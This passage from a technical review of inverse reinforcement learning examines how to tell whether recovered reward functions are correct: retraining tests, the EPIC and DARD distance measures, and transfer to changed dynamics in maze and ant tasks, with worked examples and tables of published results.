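Guided cost learning imitated the expert perfectly, but its reward, which was learned from demonstrations, was useless for training a new agent in the same setting. The f-IRL results do not show this failure. AIRL and f-IRL passed the retraining test but had trouble with new starting points, although AIRL's average of 0.53 has a standard error of 0.78.

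New agents struggle to learn from AIRL's reward because of its shape. When plotted, it forms an X, high along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere, while BC-IRL's reward slopes towards the centre from every side. An agent that starts between the arms of the X gets no guidance until it reaches one by chance. Szot and colleagues had trained the new agents for 5 million steps. After 15 million steps on AIRL's reward, the distance fell from 0.53 to 0.08, so the reward's peak was already in almost the right place.

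In a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. The 100 demonstrations used targets inside a 20-centimetre cube. New agents trained on targets from the same cube had a success rate of 100 per cent with BC-IRL's reward and 96 per cent with AIRL's. Szot and colleagues then enlarged the cube. The table compares new agents trained on each frozen reward with old policies that got no further training.

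| Side of cube | Share of targets in the original cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | BC-IRL policy | AIRL policy | Behaviour cloning | GAIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 51% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 40 cm | 13% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 55 cm | 5% | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

In the largest cube, new agents trained on AIRL's reward succeeded no more often than AIRL's old policy or behaviour cloning, while those trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded twice as often. When Szot and colleagues excluded the original cube, so that every target was new, agents scored 0.78 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.34 with AIRL's.

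The columns for rewards and policies are not directly comparable, because the new agents could train on the new targets. The comparison between the two rewards is fair. PPO reached 76 per cent with one of them, so it was able to learn the task. AIRL's reward may still have had its maximum in the right place, as it did in the plane.

### Which recent papers retrain

Some recent papers report "reward recovery" without a retraining test in the original environment. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) limit how much the reward can change in one update, much as TRPO limits changes to a policy. They prove that, with this limit, no update makes the expert's demonstrations less likely, provided the policy is exactly optimal for each reward. Their practical algorithm instead trains the policy with a few rounds of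 SAC and uses a far weaker limit. On a simple pole-balancing task, the proof requires a penalty weight of about 111,000, while the algorithm keeps it between 0.001 and 10.

From a single demonstration, the method scored 12,587 on Half-Cheetah, where the expert scored 12,266, and 5,967 on Ant, where the expert scored 5,926. But these appear to be imitation scores, earned by the policy trained together with the reward, so they don't show how well a new agent would learn from the finished reward. The proof doesn't show that the method recovers the true reward, because every reward with the same soft-optimal policy makes the demonstrations equally likely. Chen and colleagues did test the frozen reward under changed dynamics, in a lunar-landing game with added wind.

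Methods that learn a reward but not a policy have no imitation score. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes one such method and tests it in a maze and a simulated kitchen by training a SAC agent on the recovered reward.

*EvIL* (2024) reports that retraining on the final reward works poorly, and that some of the new agents may stay stuck however long they train. Retraining worked with an ensemble of reward models and resets of the policy. Both changes fit the moving-reward explanation, since resetting the policy puts unskilled behaviour back into the data. Adding a shaping term, found by an evolutionary search over 300 generations, then brought new agents up to the expert's level or beyond on Hopper and Humanoid (a simulated human body).

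### Bad reward or failed training

The success of shaping in *EvIL* suggests that some retraining failures come from reinforcement learning rather than from the recovered reward. Potential shaping cannot change which policy is optimal, so if adding it makes an agent succeed, the unshaped reward already favoured good behaviour and the agent had not found it.

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in *GRACE*, where rewards are written as Python code. A language model drafts the code from expert trajectories and revises it until the code scores the expert's states above others. On a gridworld task with two doors to open, the new agent got stuck when trained on a correct reward, until the language model added shaping.

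As a control, they also trained agents on the true reward with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps. The table shows success rates on some of their gridworld tasks.

| Task | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object (PickupLoc) | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Place an object between others | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.35 |

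The success rate of 9 per cent is almost no evidence about the quality of the recovered reward, because training on the true reward did no better. The 35 per cent on the last task is stronger evidence of a problem, because the same algorithm reached 79 per cent with the true reward. Even there, the recovered reward may favour the right behaviour and only be harder to learn from. Sapora and colleagues found that their rewards ranked expert states above the others perfectly on all of these tasks, so accurate ranking does not guarantee that a reward can train an agent.

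Scoring the new agent and the expert's trajectories by the recovered reward, counting any entropy bonus for both, takes little compute and can separate the two explanations. If the agent earns less than the expert, its training has failed, because better behaviour for that reward exists. The reward may also be wrong, but this test cannot show that. If the agent earns more than the expert and still has a low true return, the reward is wrong. This is the case for the robot in the cellar, which earns 16.1 to the expert's 6.9.

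A reward can also look better than it is in a retraining test because it is easy to learn from. On the PickupLoc task, agents did slightly better with the recovered reward than with the true one, which rewards only success. The expert's advantage function would be even easier to learn from, since it identifies the best action at every step. Agents trained on it could outperform agents trained on the true reward in a retraining test, but it could still favor the wrong actions once the dynamics change.

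## Comparing the recovered reward with the true one

A retraining score depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm as well as the reward, and it reflects only the states that the new agent visits. When researchers know the true reward, they can avoid the dependence on the algorithm by comparing the recovered reward with the true one without training an agent.

Gleave and colleagues give an example in which good behaviour hides a wrong reward. An agent can go to A, B or C. The true reward ranks them in that order, but the recovered reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on either reward goes to A, so the imitation score and the retraining test both look perfect. If A is later blocked, an agent trained on the recovered reward goes to C, the worst of the three.

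Comparing the two rewards directly reveals the error before anyone blocks A. Suppose entering A, B and C earns 2, 1 and 0 under the true reward, and 2, 0 and 1 under the recovered one. Both lists average 1, so their deviations from the average are (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). The products of the paired deviations add up to 1, and the squared deviations in each list add up to 2, so the correlation is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. The correlation would be 1 if both rewards ranked A, B and C in the same order with the same spacing.

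Plain correlation with the true reward can also be low for a good reward. For the robot with a hall and a charging dock, shaping with a potential of 5 at the dock doesn't change the optimal policy, but the correlation between the shaped and true rewards over the four place-action combinations is −0.66.

### How EPIC removes shaping and scale

Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes the shaping first and computes the correlation afterwards. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s with a random action to a random next state, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. EPIC replaces each reward R with its canonical form:

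C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄

To see why shaping disappears, add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward and write Φ̄ for the average potential. The four terms change as follows:

- R(s, a, s') changes by γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- γm(s') changes by γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s')
- −m(s) changes by −γΦ̄ + Φ(s)
- −γm̄ changes by −γ²Φ̄ + γΦ̄

These changes add up to zero, so the canonical form is the same with or without shaping. The table shows this for the robot, with γ = 0.9 and equal weight on both places.

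| Place and action | True reward | Shaped, Φ(dock) = 5 | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Hall, move | 0 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Dock, stay | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Dock, move | 1 | −4 | −0.45 |

For example, the true reward has m(hall) = 0, m(dock) = 1 and m̄ = 0.5, so moving from the hall to the dock gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The shaped reward has m(hall) = 2.25, m(dock) = −1.75 and m̄ = 0.25, so the same move also gets 4.5 − 1.575 − 2.25 − 0.225 = 0.45.

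The second step takes a set of transitions, weighted by the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms. The EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance. In the A, B, C example, the canonical form only subtracts the average from each entry reward, so with equal weight on the three places, ρ is still 0.5 and the distance is √(0.5/2) = 0.5.

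The distance can also distinguish rewards that share an optimal policy in one environment. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards, called Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. Both have the same best route when every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, the best route under Cliff stays further from a square with a large penalty. The distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although retraining on the grid without slips could reveal no difference.

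Simpler measures did worse on shaped rewards. One such measure correlates episode returns. Shaping changes a return only by the potential of the starting state, so this measure works if every episode starts in the same place. When starting points vary, shaping changes the returns by different amounts. In a task where a point moves along a line, two equivalent rewards were 0.56 apart by this measure and less than 0.001 apart by EPIC. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training agents for the same purpose would have taken about four hours.

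### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose. Take one policy that is optimal for the true reward R and another that is optimal for the recovered reward. The second policy's true return falls short of the first's by at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward, and K depends on the coverage distribution. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition must be at most K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution. Under that condition, the bound holds even for dynamics the learner has never encountered.

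The bound is too loose to be much use in practice. The robot has eight combinations of place, action and next place, including those its dynamics rule out. With equal weight on all eight, K is 8, and the factor in front of ‖R‖₂ D is 16 × 8 × 10 = 1,280. The robot can never lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only if the distance is about 0.01 or less. There is no matching lower bound, because in an environment where actions have no effect, an agent loses nothing by optimizing even a terrible reward.

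The condition on K matters more than the size of the bound. State-action AIRL ideally recovers the reward log π(a|s). On the four transitions possible for the robot in training, this reward has the same canonical form as the true one, so the distance between them is 0. But if someone rewires the robot so that "stay" and "move" swap effects, an agent trained on log π(a|s) ignores the dock.

This is consistent with the bound, because after the rewiring the robot makes transitions that had no weight in the comparison, so no finite K satisfies the condition. If the comparison gives equal weight to all eight combinations, the distance rises to 0.71. The canonical true reward then depends only on where the robot ends up, while log π depends only on where it starts and the action it takes, and the two are uncorrelated. Measuring the distance only on transitions from the training environment therefore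 cannot show that a reward will transfer.

### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on PointMaze, a task from Fu and colleagues' transfer experiment. In this task, a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. In the changed maze, the wall has moved, and a policy from the training maze runs into it.

They trained the expert with PPO on the true reward and gave AIRL 100,000 steps of its demonstrations. AIRL's results vary a lot between runs, so they trained it five times and kept the run with the highest true return. For comparison, they also learned rewards by regression on the true reward's values and from preferences between short clips, labeled using the true reward. These two methods had far more information than AIRL, so the experiment tests the distance measure and can't fairly rank the learning methods.

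The table shows EPIC distances from the true reward under three coverage distributions: rollouts of a random policy, rollouts of the expert, and a mixture of the two. The last two columns give the true returns of new agents, averaged over nine training runs. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Imitation score | New agent, training maze | New agent, changed maze |
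|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Both versions of AIRL imitated the expert about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the rewards they recovered performed very poorly, even in the original maze. This shows that a method can imitate well without recovering a reward that is useful for retraining. The *f-IRL* retraining results could not show this clearly, because AIRL had already failed to imitate the expert there. Selecting the best of five runs should have helped AIRL, which makes the poor retraining results more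 striking.

The distances indicate that the new agents did poorly partly because of the recovered reward, and not only because of their training. For the state-action version, a distance of 0.78 corresponds to a correlation of −0.20 with the true reward after shaping is removed, and the 0.93 measured on expert rollouts corresponds to −0.73. The state-only version does resemble the true reward, with a correlation of 0.35 on random rollouts and 0.67 on the mixture, but this did not help the new agents much.

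Gleave and colleagues suggest that the failure in the original maze occurs because the rewards are reasonable on the transitions AIRL's own policy makes, but not on those a new agent makes while it is still learning. Entanglement with the training dynamics cannot explain this failure, because even an exact log π would have been good enough in that maze.

Except for Mirage, rewards close to the true one produced good returns in both mazes. Of the four learned rewards, two are very close to the true reward and two are far from it, so these final results are weak evidence about distances in between. Gleave and colleagues also measured the distance and the loss in return repeatedly while the rewards were being learned, and the two followed each other closely.

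### The problem of coverage

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The random policy rarely reaches that spot, and the expert is even less likely to. With coverage from the random policy, Mirage therefore looks closer to the true reward than the regression reward does, yet new agents trained on Mirage scored about −30.

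The error appears only with the mixture, which switches between the expert and random actions with a probability of 5 per cent at each step. The expert's actions therefore often take the agent round the wall, and the random ones then lead it away from the goal. On these rollouts, the distance from Mirage to the true reward is 0.40, about the same as for state-only AIRL.

The hidden spot resembles the cellar that the robot's expert never entered, but researchers who plant a mirage know where to look for it, while an error in a recovered reward could be anywhere. A new agent trained on the recovered reward searches for high rewards, so it may find an error that a comparison on a fixed set of transitions would miss. It may also miss an error, such as one behind a wall that is absent from the next maze. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that any test, including retraining, is informative only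 about the transitions it visits.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions", which introduced EPIC, recommends comparing rewards on a broad range of plausible transitions. Expert rollouts are too narrow because they follow a single path to the goal. Pairing states at random covers the whole space but puts much of the weight on impossible transitions. In tests with deliberately bad choices, such as rollouts confined to a small area without the goal, EPIC's ranking of the rewards changed in only one case, while the ranking by episode returns changed in all of them.

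### Rewards on impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical form uses impossible transitions even when every transition in the coverage distribution is possible. The average m(s) draws the next state at random, regardless of whether any action leads there from s. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A network that learned its reward from real movements had no such transitions in its training data, so its output on them is likely to be arbitrary, and this error affects the EPIC distance.

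Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next states from a model of the dynamics instead. Let S' be a state that a random action can reach from s, and S'' one that a random action can reach from s'. DARD transforms the reward to

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

and then applies the same correlation and distance formula as EPIC. Shaping cancels as before. The last term can still pair states that no single action connects, because S' follows s while S'' follows s', but the two are usually close together.

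Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on two tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm must reach a target. For each reward, the table shows its distance from the true reward, measured on rollouts of a random policy, and the true return of agents trained on it. All values are averages over five runs.

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
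|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.4 |
| True reward with shaping | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 78.4 |
| Same, but noise on impossible transitions | 0.64 | 0.00 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Regression, trained on random pairs of states | 0.01 | 0.01 | 11.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

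Agents trained on the rewards in the two regression rows performed about equally well, but only one of those rewards had been trained on impossible pairs of states. In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance between the other reward and the true one is as large as it would be for an unrelated reward. This task exaggerates the effect because Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the network a feature that becomes extreme when the balls jump.

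The evidence that DARD predicts returns is weaker. In Reacher, DARD correctly places the preference reward further from the true reward than the regression reward is, while EPIC reverses the order. But DARD's distances for the two rewards are 0.06 and 0.05, too close to suggest returns as far apart as 32.8 and 82.3.

DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same, so it cannot be used to evaluate a reward meant to work after they change. EPIC was designed for that case. DARD also did badly on PointMaze, where one small step hardly changes the reward and noise in a learned reward dominates the comparison. It measured a distance of 0.20 between a reward learned by regression and the true reward, while EPIC measured 0.01. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, DARD's distance fell to 0.02.

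None of their learned rewards came from inverse reinforcement learning, and the objection about impossible transitions applies much less to AIRL. AIRL's recovered reward g does not take the next state as input, so an impossible next state cannot affect its output. Even the full f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) evaluates each network on one state at a time. The large distances for AIRL in PointMaze are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of impossible transitions.

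### Errors that shaping cannot explain

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, simplified the reward and then looked for the errors by eye. Their program searches for the potential shaping that makes the reward as simple as possible, with most values close to zero or with smooth changes from one step to the next. Potential shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so the simplified reward is equivalent to the original.

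On a ten-by-ten grid, Jenner and Gleave disguised a reward of 1 at a goal square by adding various shaping terms, including a random one. Their program recovered something close to the original reward each time. They then ran the program on a reward that AIRL had learned from expert rollouts on the same kind of grid. No potential brought this reward close to the true one, and they conclude that AIRL had not simply learned a complicated but valid version of the true reward. A reward learned from preferences was also noisy, but it differed less from the true reward.

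In a grid where every move succeeds, a soft-optimal expert's advantage on every possible transition is the true reward plus a shaping term, so a perfectly trained AIRL would return a reward that the program could simplify. The remaining difference must therefore come from something other than the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, such as squares the expert rarely visited, incomplete training or an expert that was not soft-optimal. Jenner and Gleave show the rewards as coloured maps and do not measure the distance between them, so the size of the error is unclear.

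### Raw correlations for a newer method

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* reports direct comparisons for a range of current methods. Its own method, LFIRL, recovers a reward without alternating between reward and policy:

1. Train a diffusion model on the demonstrations. This is a network that turns random noise into an expert-like action in small steps, and in doing so it learns in which direction to change an action to make it more probable for the expert.
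2. Fit a Q-function to these directions. For a soft-optimal expert, log π and Q differ only by V(s), so both change in the same way as the action changes. An extra term keeps Q higher for the expert's action than for slightly altered ones.
3. Choose an offset for each state, since the directions reveal nothing about how good one state is compared with another.
4. Compute V from Q and fit the reward to Q(s, a) − γV(s').

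In the third step, one number per state is left undetermined, which is the ambiguity Cao and colleagues describe. LFIRL chooses these offsets mainly to make the implied rewards small in the least-squares sense. In tasks with terminal states, it also uses the fact that those states have zero value.

If all four combinations are weighted equally and a small penalty on the offset is left out, this rule would give the robot −0.47 for staying in the hall, 0.02 for moving to the dock, 0.47 for staying at the dock and −0.02 for leaving it. These rewards have a correlation of 0.67 with the true ones, while log π has a correlation of 0. Both fit the robot's behaviour exactly, so the higher correlation comes from the preference for small rewards, not from extra information in the demonstrations.

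This matters for the reported results because they are plain correlations, which, unlike EPIC, don't remove shaping. The table gives the Pearson correlation followed by the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the rewards. In the three mazes, a point has to reach a goal. In the other tasks, a robot arm works in a kitchen, a pusher moves a T-shaped block, and a simulated hand turns a pen.

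| Task | Source of demonstrations | LFIRL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | Planner and controller | 0.83, 0.91 | 0.65, 0.86 |
| Medium maze | Planner and controller | 0.76, 0.82 | 0.63, 0.74 |
| Large maze | Planner and controller | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Kitchen | Unclear | 0.67, 0.81 | 0.44, 0.63 |
| Push-T | Unclear | 0.72, 0.81 | 0.69, 0.74 |
| Pen | RL-trained policy | 0.79, 0.85 | 0.75, 0.71 |
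| Average | | 0.77, 0.85 | 0.66, 0.74 |

LFIRL's reward has a higher correlation with the true reward than AIRL's on every task. But a shaped reward can correlate poorly with the true one and still produce the same optimal policy, so AIRL may have learned either worse rewards or equivalent ones. EPIC distances on the same samples would help to tell which.

Most of the demonstrations did not come from agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. According to Farama Foundation's *Point Maze*, part of the documentation for a public collection of datasets, the maze data come from a planner that chooses waypoints and a simple controller that steers towards them. The controller keeps track of which waypoints it has reached, so its actions depend on more than the current state, and no policy of the form π(a|s) describes them exactly. Farama Foundation's *Complete* lists 19 demonstrations for the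 kitchen data but does not name the algorithm that produced them. Only the pen data are confirmed to come from an expert trained by reinforcement learning, which Farama Foundation's *Expert* describes as a fine-tuned policy. On that task, LFIRL's lead is small in Pearson correlation (0.79 against 0.75) but larger in rank correlation.

It is also unclear which true reward the comparison used for the mazes. Farama Foundation's *Umaze* describes a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The rank correlation between a two-valued reward and a reward with no ties cannot exceed 0.87, but LFIRL's figure for this maze is 0.91, so the calculation may have used the denser reward that the collection also offers.

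The retraining results are less uniform than the correlations. SAC agents trained on LFIRL's rewards succeeded 98 per cent of the time in the U-shaped maze, 39 per cent in the medium one and 31 per cent in the large one, although the correlations in the large maze were about as high as in the U-shaped one. The larger mazes may simply be harder to learn, and without agents trained on the true reward as a control, one can't tell how much of the failure is due to the recovered reward. The results also depend on tuning. Halving the required gap between the Q-values of expert and altered actions cut success in the U-shaped maze from 98 to 57 per cent, and doubling it cut success to 61.

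A separate experiment did use experts trained with SAC, on three simulated robots. LFIRL's returns were 90 per cent of the expert's on Swimmer, 84 per cent on Walker and 83 per cent on Hopper when an agent with no reward was assumed to choose its actions uniformly at random. Under a different assumption about that agent, the figure fell to 66 per cent on Swimmer and rose to 94 per cent on Hopper. The results include no correlations between the recovered and true rewards, and the returns alone cannot show how closely the two match.

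### Known rewards in language models

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also compared recovered and known rewards directly, using a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on five known reward models, which are networks that score a response to a prompt. They then trained a new network to pick out the fine-tuned model's response from among several by the original model. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known rewards. New models trained on these scores were nearly as good as the first fine-tuned ones, winning 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. This setting avoids much of the ambiguity of control tasks because each response receives a single score as a whole and no later state follows it. The ideal fine-tuned model makes a response more probable in proportion to the exponential of its scaled reward, so the change in log probability gives the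 reward up to scale and a constant for each prompt. In a control task, the same calculation gives an advantage, which mixes the immediate reward with the value of the states that follow.

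## Using the recovered reward under changed dynamics

A reward that only encodes the expert's policy can pass the retraining test, but it fails the transfer test if copying the expert's actions no longer works under the new dynamics.

The rewired robot's "stay" and "move" actions have swapped effects. Before the swap, the soft-optimal expert spent 71 per cent of its steps at the dock. A copy of its policy still selects "move" in the hall and "stay" at the dock 71 per cent of the time, so it now spends only 29 per cent of its steps at the dock.

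Training a new soft-optimal agent on log π(a|s) gives the same 29 per cent. If every state has a value V of 0, then Q(s, a) is log π(a|s), because the next state adds nothing wherever the action leads. The logarithm of the sum of exp Q over actions is then log 1 = 0, which matches the assumed value. This holds under any dynamics, so the new agent learns exactly the expert's old action probabilities, however long it trains. With the true reward, it would learn to swap the two actions and get back to 71 per cent.

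### AIRL's three transfer tests

Fu and colleagues began with their random problems of 16 states and 4 actions, where state-only AIRL had recovered the true reward and state-action AIRL a shaped advantage. They drew new transition probabilities, kept the learned rewards fixed, and computed a policy for each by value iteration. The policy for the state-only reward did as well as the policy for the true reward, while the one for the state-action reward barely beat choosing actions at random. Value iteration solves such small problems almost exactly, so the difference must come from the rewards. Because the new dynamics are unrelated to the old ones, an action that used to lead towards the rewarded state generally no longer does.

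The second test used the point-mass maze. To reach its goal, the point had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right in the changed maze. Only agents trained on state-only AIRL rewards consistently reached the goal. State-action rewards encouraged new agents to take the old route, which the wall now blocked. Scores in this maze are negative, and closer to zero is better. A policy copied from GAIL scored −29.9, and agents trained on GAN-GCL's two rewards scored −40.2 and −41.8.

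In the third test, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank the two front legs of a four-legged ant. The healthy ant runs sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face forward and then crawl with its hind legs. Agents trained on the state-only AIRL reward learned to do this and scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 for agents trained on the true reward. GAIL's copied policy scored −58.8, and GAN-GCL's rewards led to scores of −44.8 and −43.4. None of the alternatives to state-only AIRL moved the ant forward.

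Fu and colleagues write that AIRL's rewards still produce "optimal or near-optimal behavior" in the new environments. That is accurate for the random problems. On the ant, AIRL's reward does succeed in producing forward crawling, but the score of 130.3 is far from optimal. It is only 41 per cent of the score for the true reward, and it closes 51 per cent of the gap between the copied policy's −58.8 and that score.

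Both agents were trained with TRPO, so a weaker training algorithm can't explain the gap. Either the recovered reward favours a worse gait, or it is harder to learn from. Scoring both agents by the recovered reward, as in the check described for retraining, would help show which.

### Copied policies and retrained agents

GAIL's policy is run in the new environment without further training, while AIRL's reward is used to train a new agent there. The difference between 130.3 and −58.8 therefore reflects the extra training as well as the quality of the reward.

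State-action AIRL is a much better control. Its new agents get the same training in the changed environment as those of state-only AIRL, and the main difference is that its reward can also depend on the action. Its failure is the best evidence in these experiments for restricting the reward to states.

GAN-GCL's agents also train in the new environment, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method performs badly even on the original tasks. Its low transfer scores are therefore weak evidence about whether its rewards are entangled with the training dynamics.

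A stronger GAIL baseline would keep training in the changed environment against the old demonstrations, using a discriminator that takes only states as input. If this baseline did as well as AIRL, there would be little reason to save a reward for these tasks.

*oIRL* (2020) describes a version of AIRL that learns options, reusable sub-policies that each run for several steps. Its transfer experiment uses two gridworld tasks. In one, the agent learns to cross a field of lava through a gap in the middle, and the gap then moves to the right. In the other, a barrier in a maze changes. PPO agents trained on the true reward scored 1.00 on both tasks, while ordinary AIRL scored 0.64 on the lava task and 0.11 in the maze. The version with four options scored highest on the lava task. But the experiment transfers the policy directly instead of training a new agent on the recovered reward, so these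 scores can't show that options lead to a better reward, though they may well produce more adaptable policies.

### Repeating the maze and ant tests

Qureshi and colleagues ran AIRL on both continuous tasks as a baseline for EAIRL. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports another comparison, which used public code based on PPO. The table shows the true returns of agents trained in the changed environments, averaged over five runs. The last row gives results for EAIRL and a state-only version of AIRL with weighted entropy.

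| Reward used for training | Ant, Fu and colleagues | Ant, Qureshi and colleagues | Ant, *Weighted Maximum Entropy* | Maze, Qureshi and colleagues | Maze, *Weighted Maximum Entropy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 | 432.7 | – | −5.0 | – |
| AIRL, state-only | 130.3 | 175.5 | 111.7 | −8.1 | −8.9 |
| AIRL, state-action | No forward movement | 46.1 | −15.8 | −19.3 | −28.8 |
| Proposed alternative | – | 348.4 | 298.1 | −7.0 | −8.8 |

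Both reruns reproduce AIRL's main result that the state-only reward transfers much better than the state-action one on both tasks. In Qureshi and colleagues' experiment, state-only AIRL again reached 41 per cent of the true reward's score on the ant, although the raw scores differed from the original ones.

This agreement also suggests that AIRL's success on the ant task didn't depend on using a linear reward function. Fu and colleagues used a linear function for the reward g and a neural network only for the shaping term h. That could have made the task easier, because a linear function can represent "move forward" if the ant's velocity is among its inputs, but it can't represent most wrong rewards. Qureshi and colleagues used a two-layer network for the reward and got the same 41 per cent.

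*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) tested a version of AIRL that also trains on data from earlier policies. The altered ant did not learn to walk using the recovered reward. The method completed the maze task, but its performance varied a lot. Arnob suggests that Fu and colleagues' original ant may have made relearning easier because they had shortened two of its legs and lengthened the other two.

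In Gleave and colleagues' EPIC experiment, AIRL's rewards also failed in the changed maze. But new agents trained on those rewards had already failed in the original maze, so the changed wall can't be the main cause.

### Higher scores on the disabled ant

EAIRL's results are surprising because its reward depends on the action, and according to the theory of disentangled rewards, such a reward may not transfer to new dynamics. On the ant, EAIRL reached 81 per cent of the score obtained with the true reward, twice AIRL's percentage. In the maze, it scored only slightly higher than state-only AIRL.

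EAIRL keeps AIRL's discriminator but replaces the learned shaping function h with the state's empowerment, Φ(s). Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action influences what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the action and the next state. An ant on its back has little empowerment if it can't change its position much by moving its legs. EAIRL estimates empowerment using an inverse model, a network that predicts the action from the states before and after it. It also adds a term that encourages empowerment to the policy's training objective.

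If the learner matches the expert exactly and the dynamics are deterministic, AIRL's formula for the discriminator gives

r(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + Φ(s) − γΦ(s')

This reward belongs to the family that Cao and colleagues describe, with empowerment in place of the value function. It would be the true reward only if empowerment happened to equal the expert's value function plus a constant.

In both the hall and the dock, the robot's two actions lead to two different outcomes, so its empowerment is log 2 ≈ 0.69 in each place. The last two terms then add up to 0.69 − 0.9 × 0.69 ≈ 0.07 for every action. EAIRL would therefore recover log π plus a constant, and an agent trained on this reward would still spend only 29 per cent of its steps at the dock after the rewiring.

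The good result on the ant therefore needs another explanation. Qureshi and colleagues argue that encouraging empowerment keeps the learner from settling too early on a narrow imitation of the expert. That would give the discriminator more varied behaviour to learn from, much like the changes that helped new agents in the retraining tests. But EAIRL differs from state-action AIRL in both its shaping function and its policy objective, so comparing the two can't show which change helped.

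Qureshi and colleagues attribute state-only AIRL's lower score to the missing action penalty, as they did for its imitation scores. The missing penalty may explain part of the gap, but it doesn't limit state-only rewards to 41 per cent, since the weighted version of AIRL in the table also has a state-only reward and scored 298.1, compared with 111.7 for ordinary AIRL.

That method gives each state its own entropy weight μ(s), so the model can treat an expert as careful in some places and haphazard in others. The policy is supposed to maximise f − μ(s) log π(a|s). The formula printed in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does something else. It multiplies π(a|s) by exp μ(s) in the discriminator, which leads to the reward

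f − μ(s) − log π(a|s)

Here μ(s) only raises or lowers the reward of a state and leaves the weight on entropy unchanged. To get the intended reward, the discriminator would need π(a|s) raised to the power μ(s). The code may well do this, but the printed derivation can't explain the improvement.

GAIL's result in the same experiment is puzzling. With weighted entropy, it scored −7.4 in the changed maze, better than every version of AIRL. Unlike in the original test, GAIL's policy was trained further in the changed maze, but it is unclear which reward this training used. The score therefore can't be compared directly with Fu and colleagues' −29.9 for a copied policy.

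In the ant test, new agents also scored 141.1 with a reward from f-IRL and 145.5 with one from the neural maximum-entropy method. The accompanying table lists 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward, both of which match Fu and colleagues' figures. A new run of AIRL did not reach the published score. For GAIL's copied policy on the ant, the table lists −29.9, which is Fu and colleagues' figure for the maze. Their figure for the ant is −58.8.

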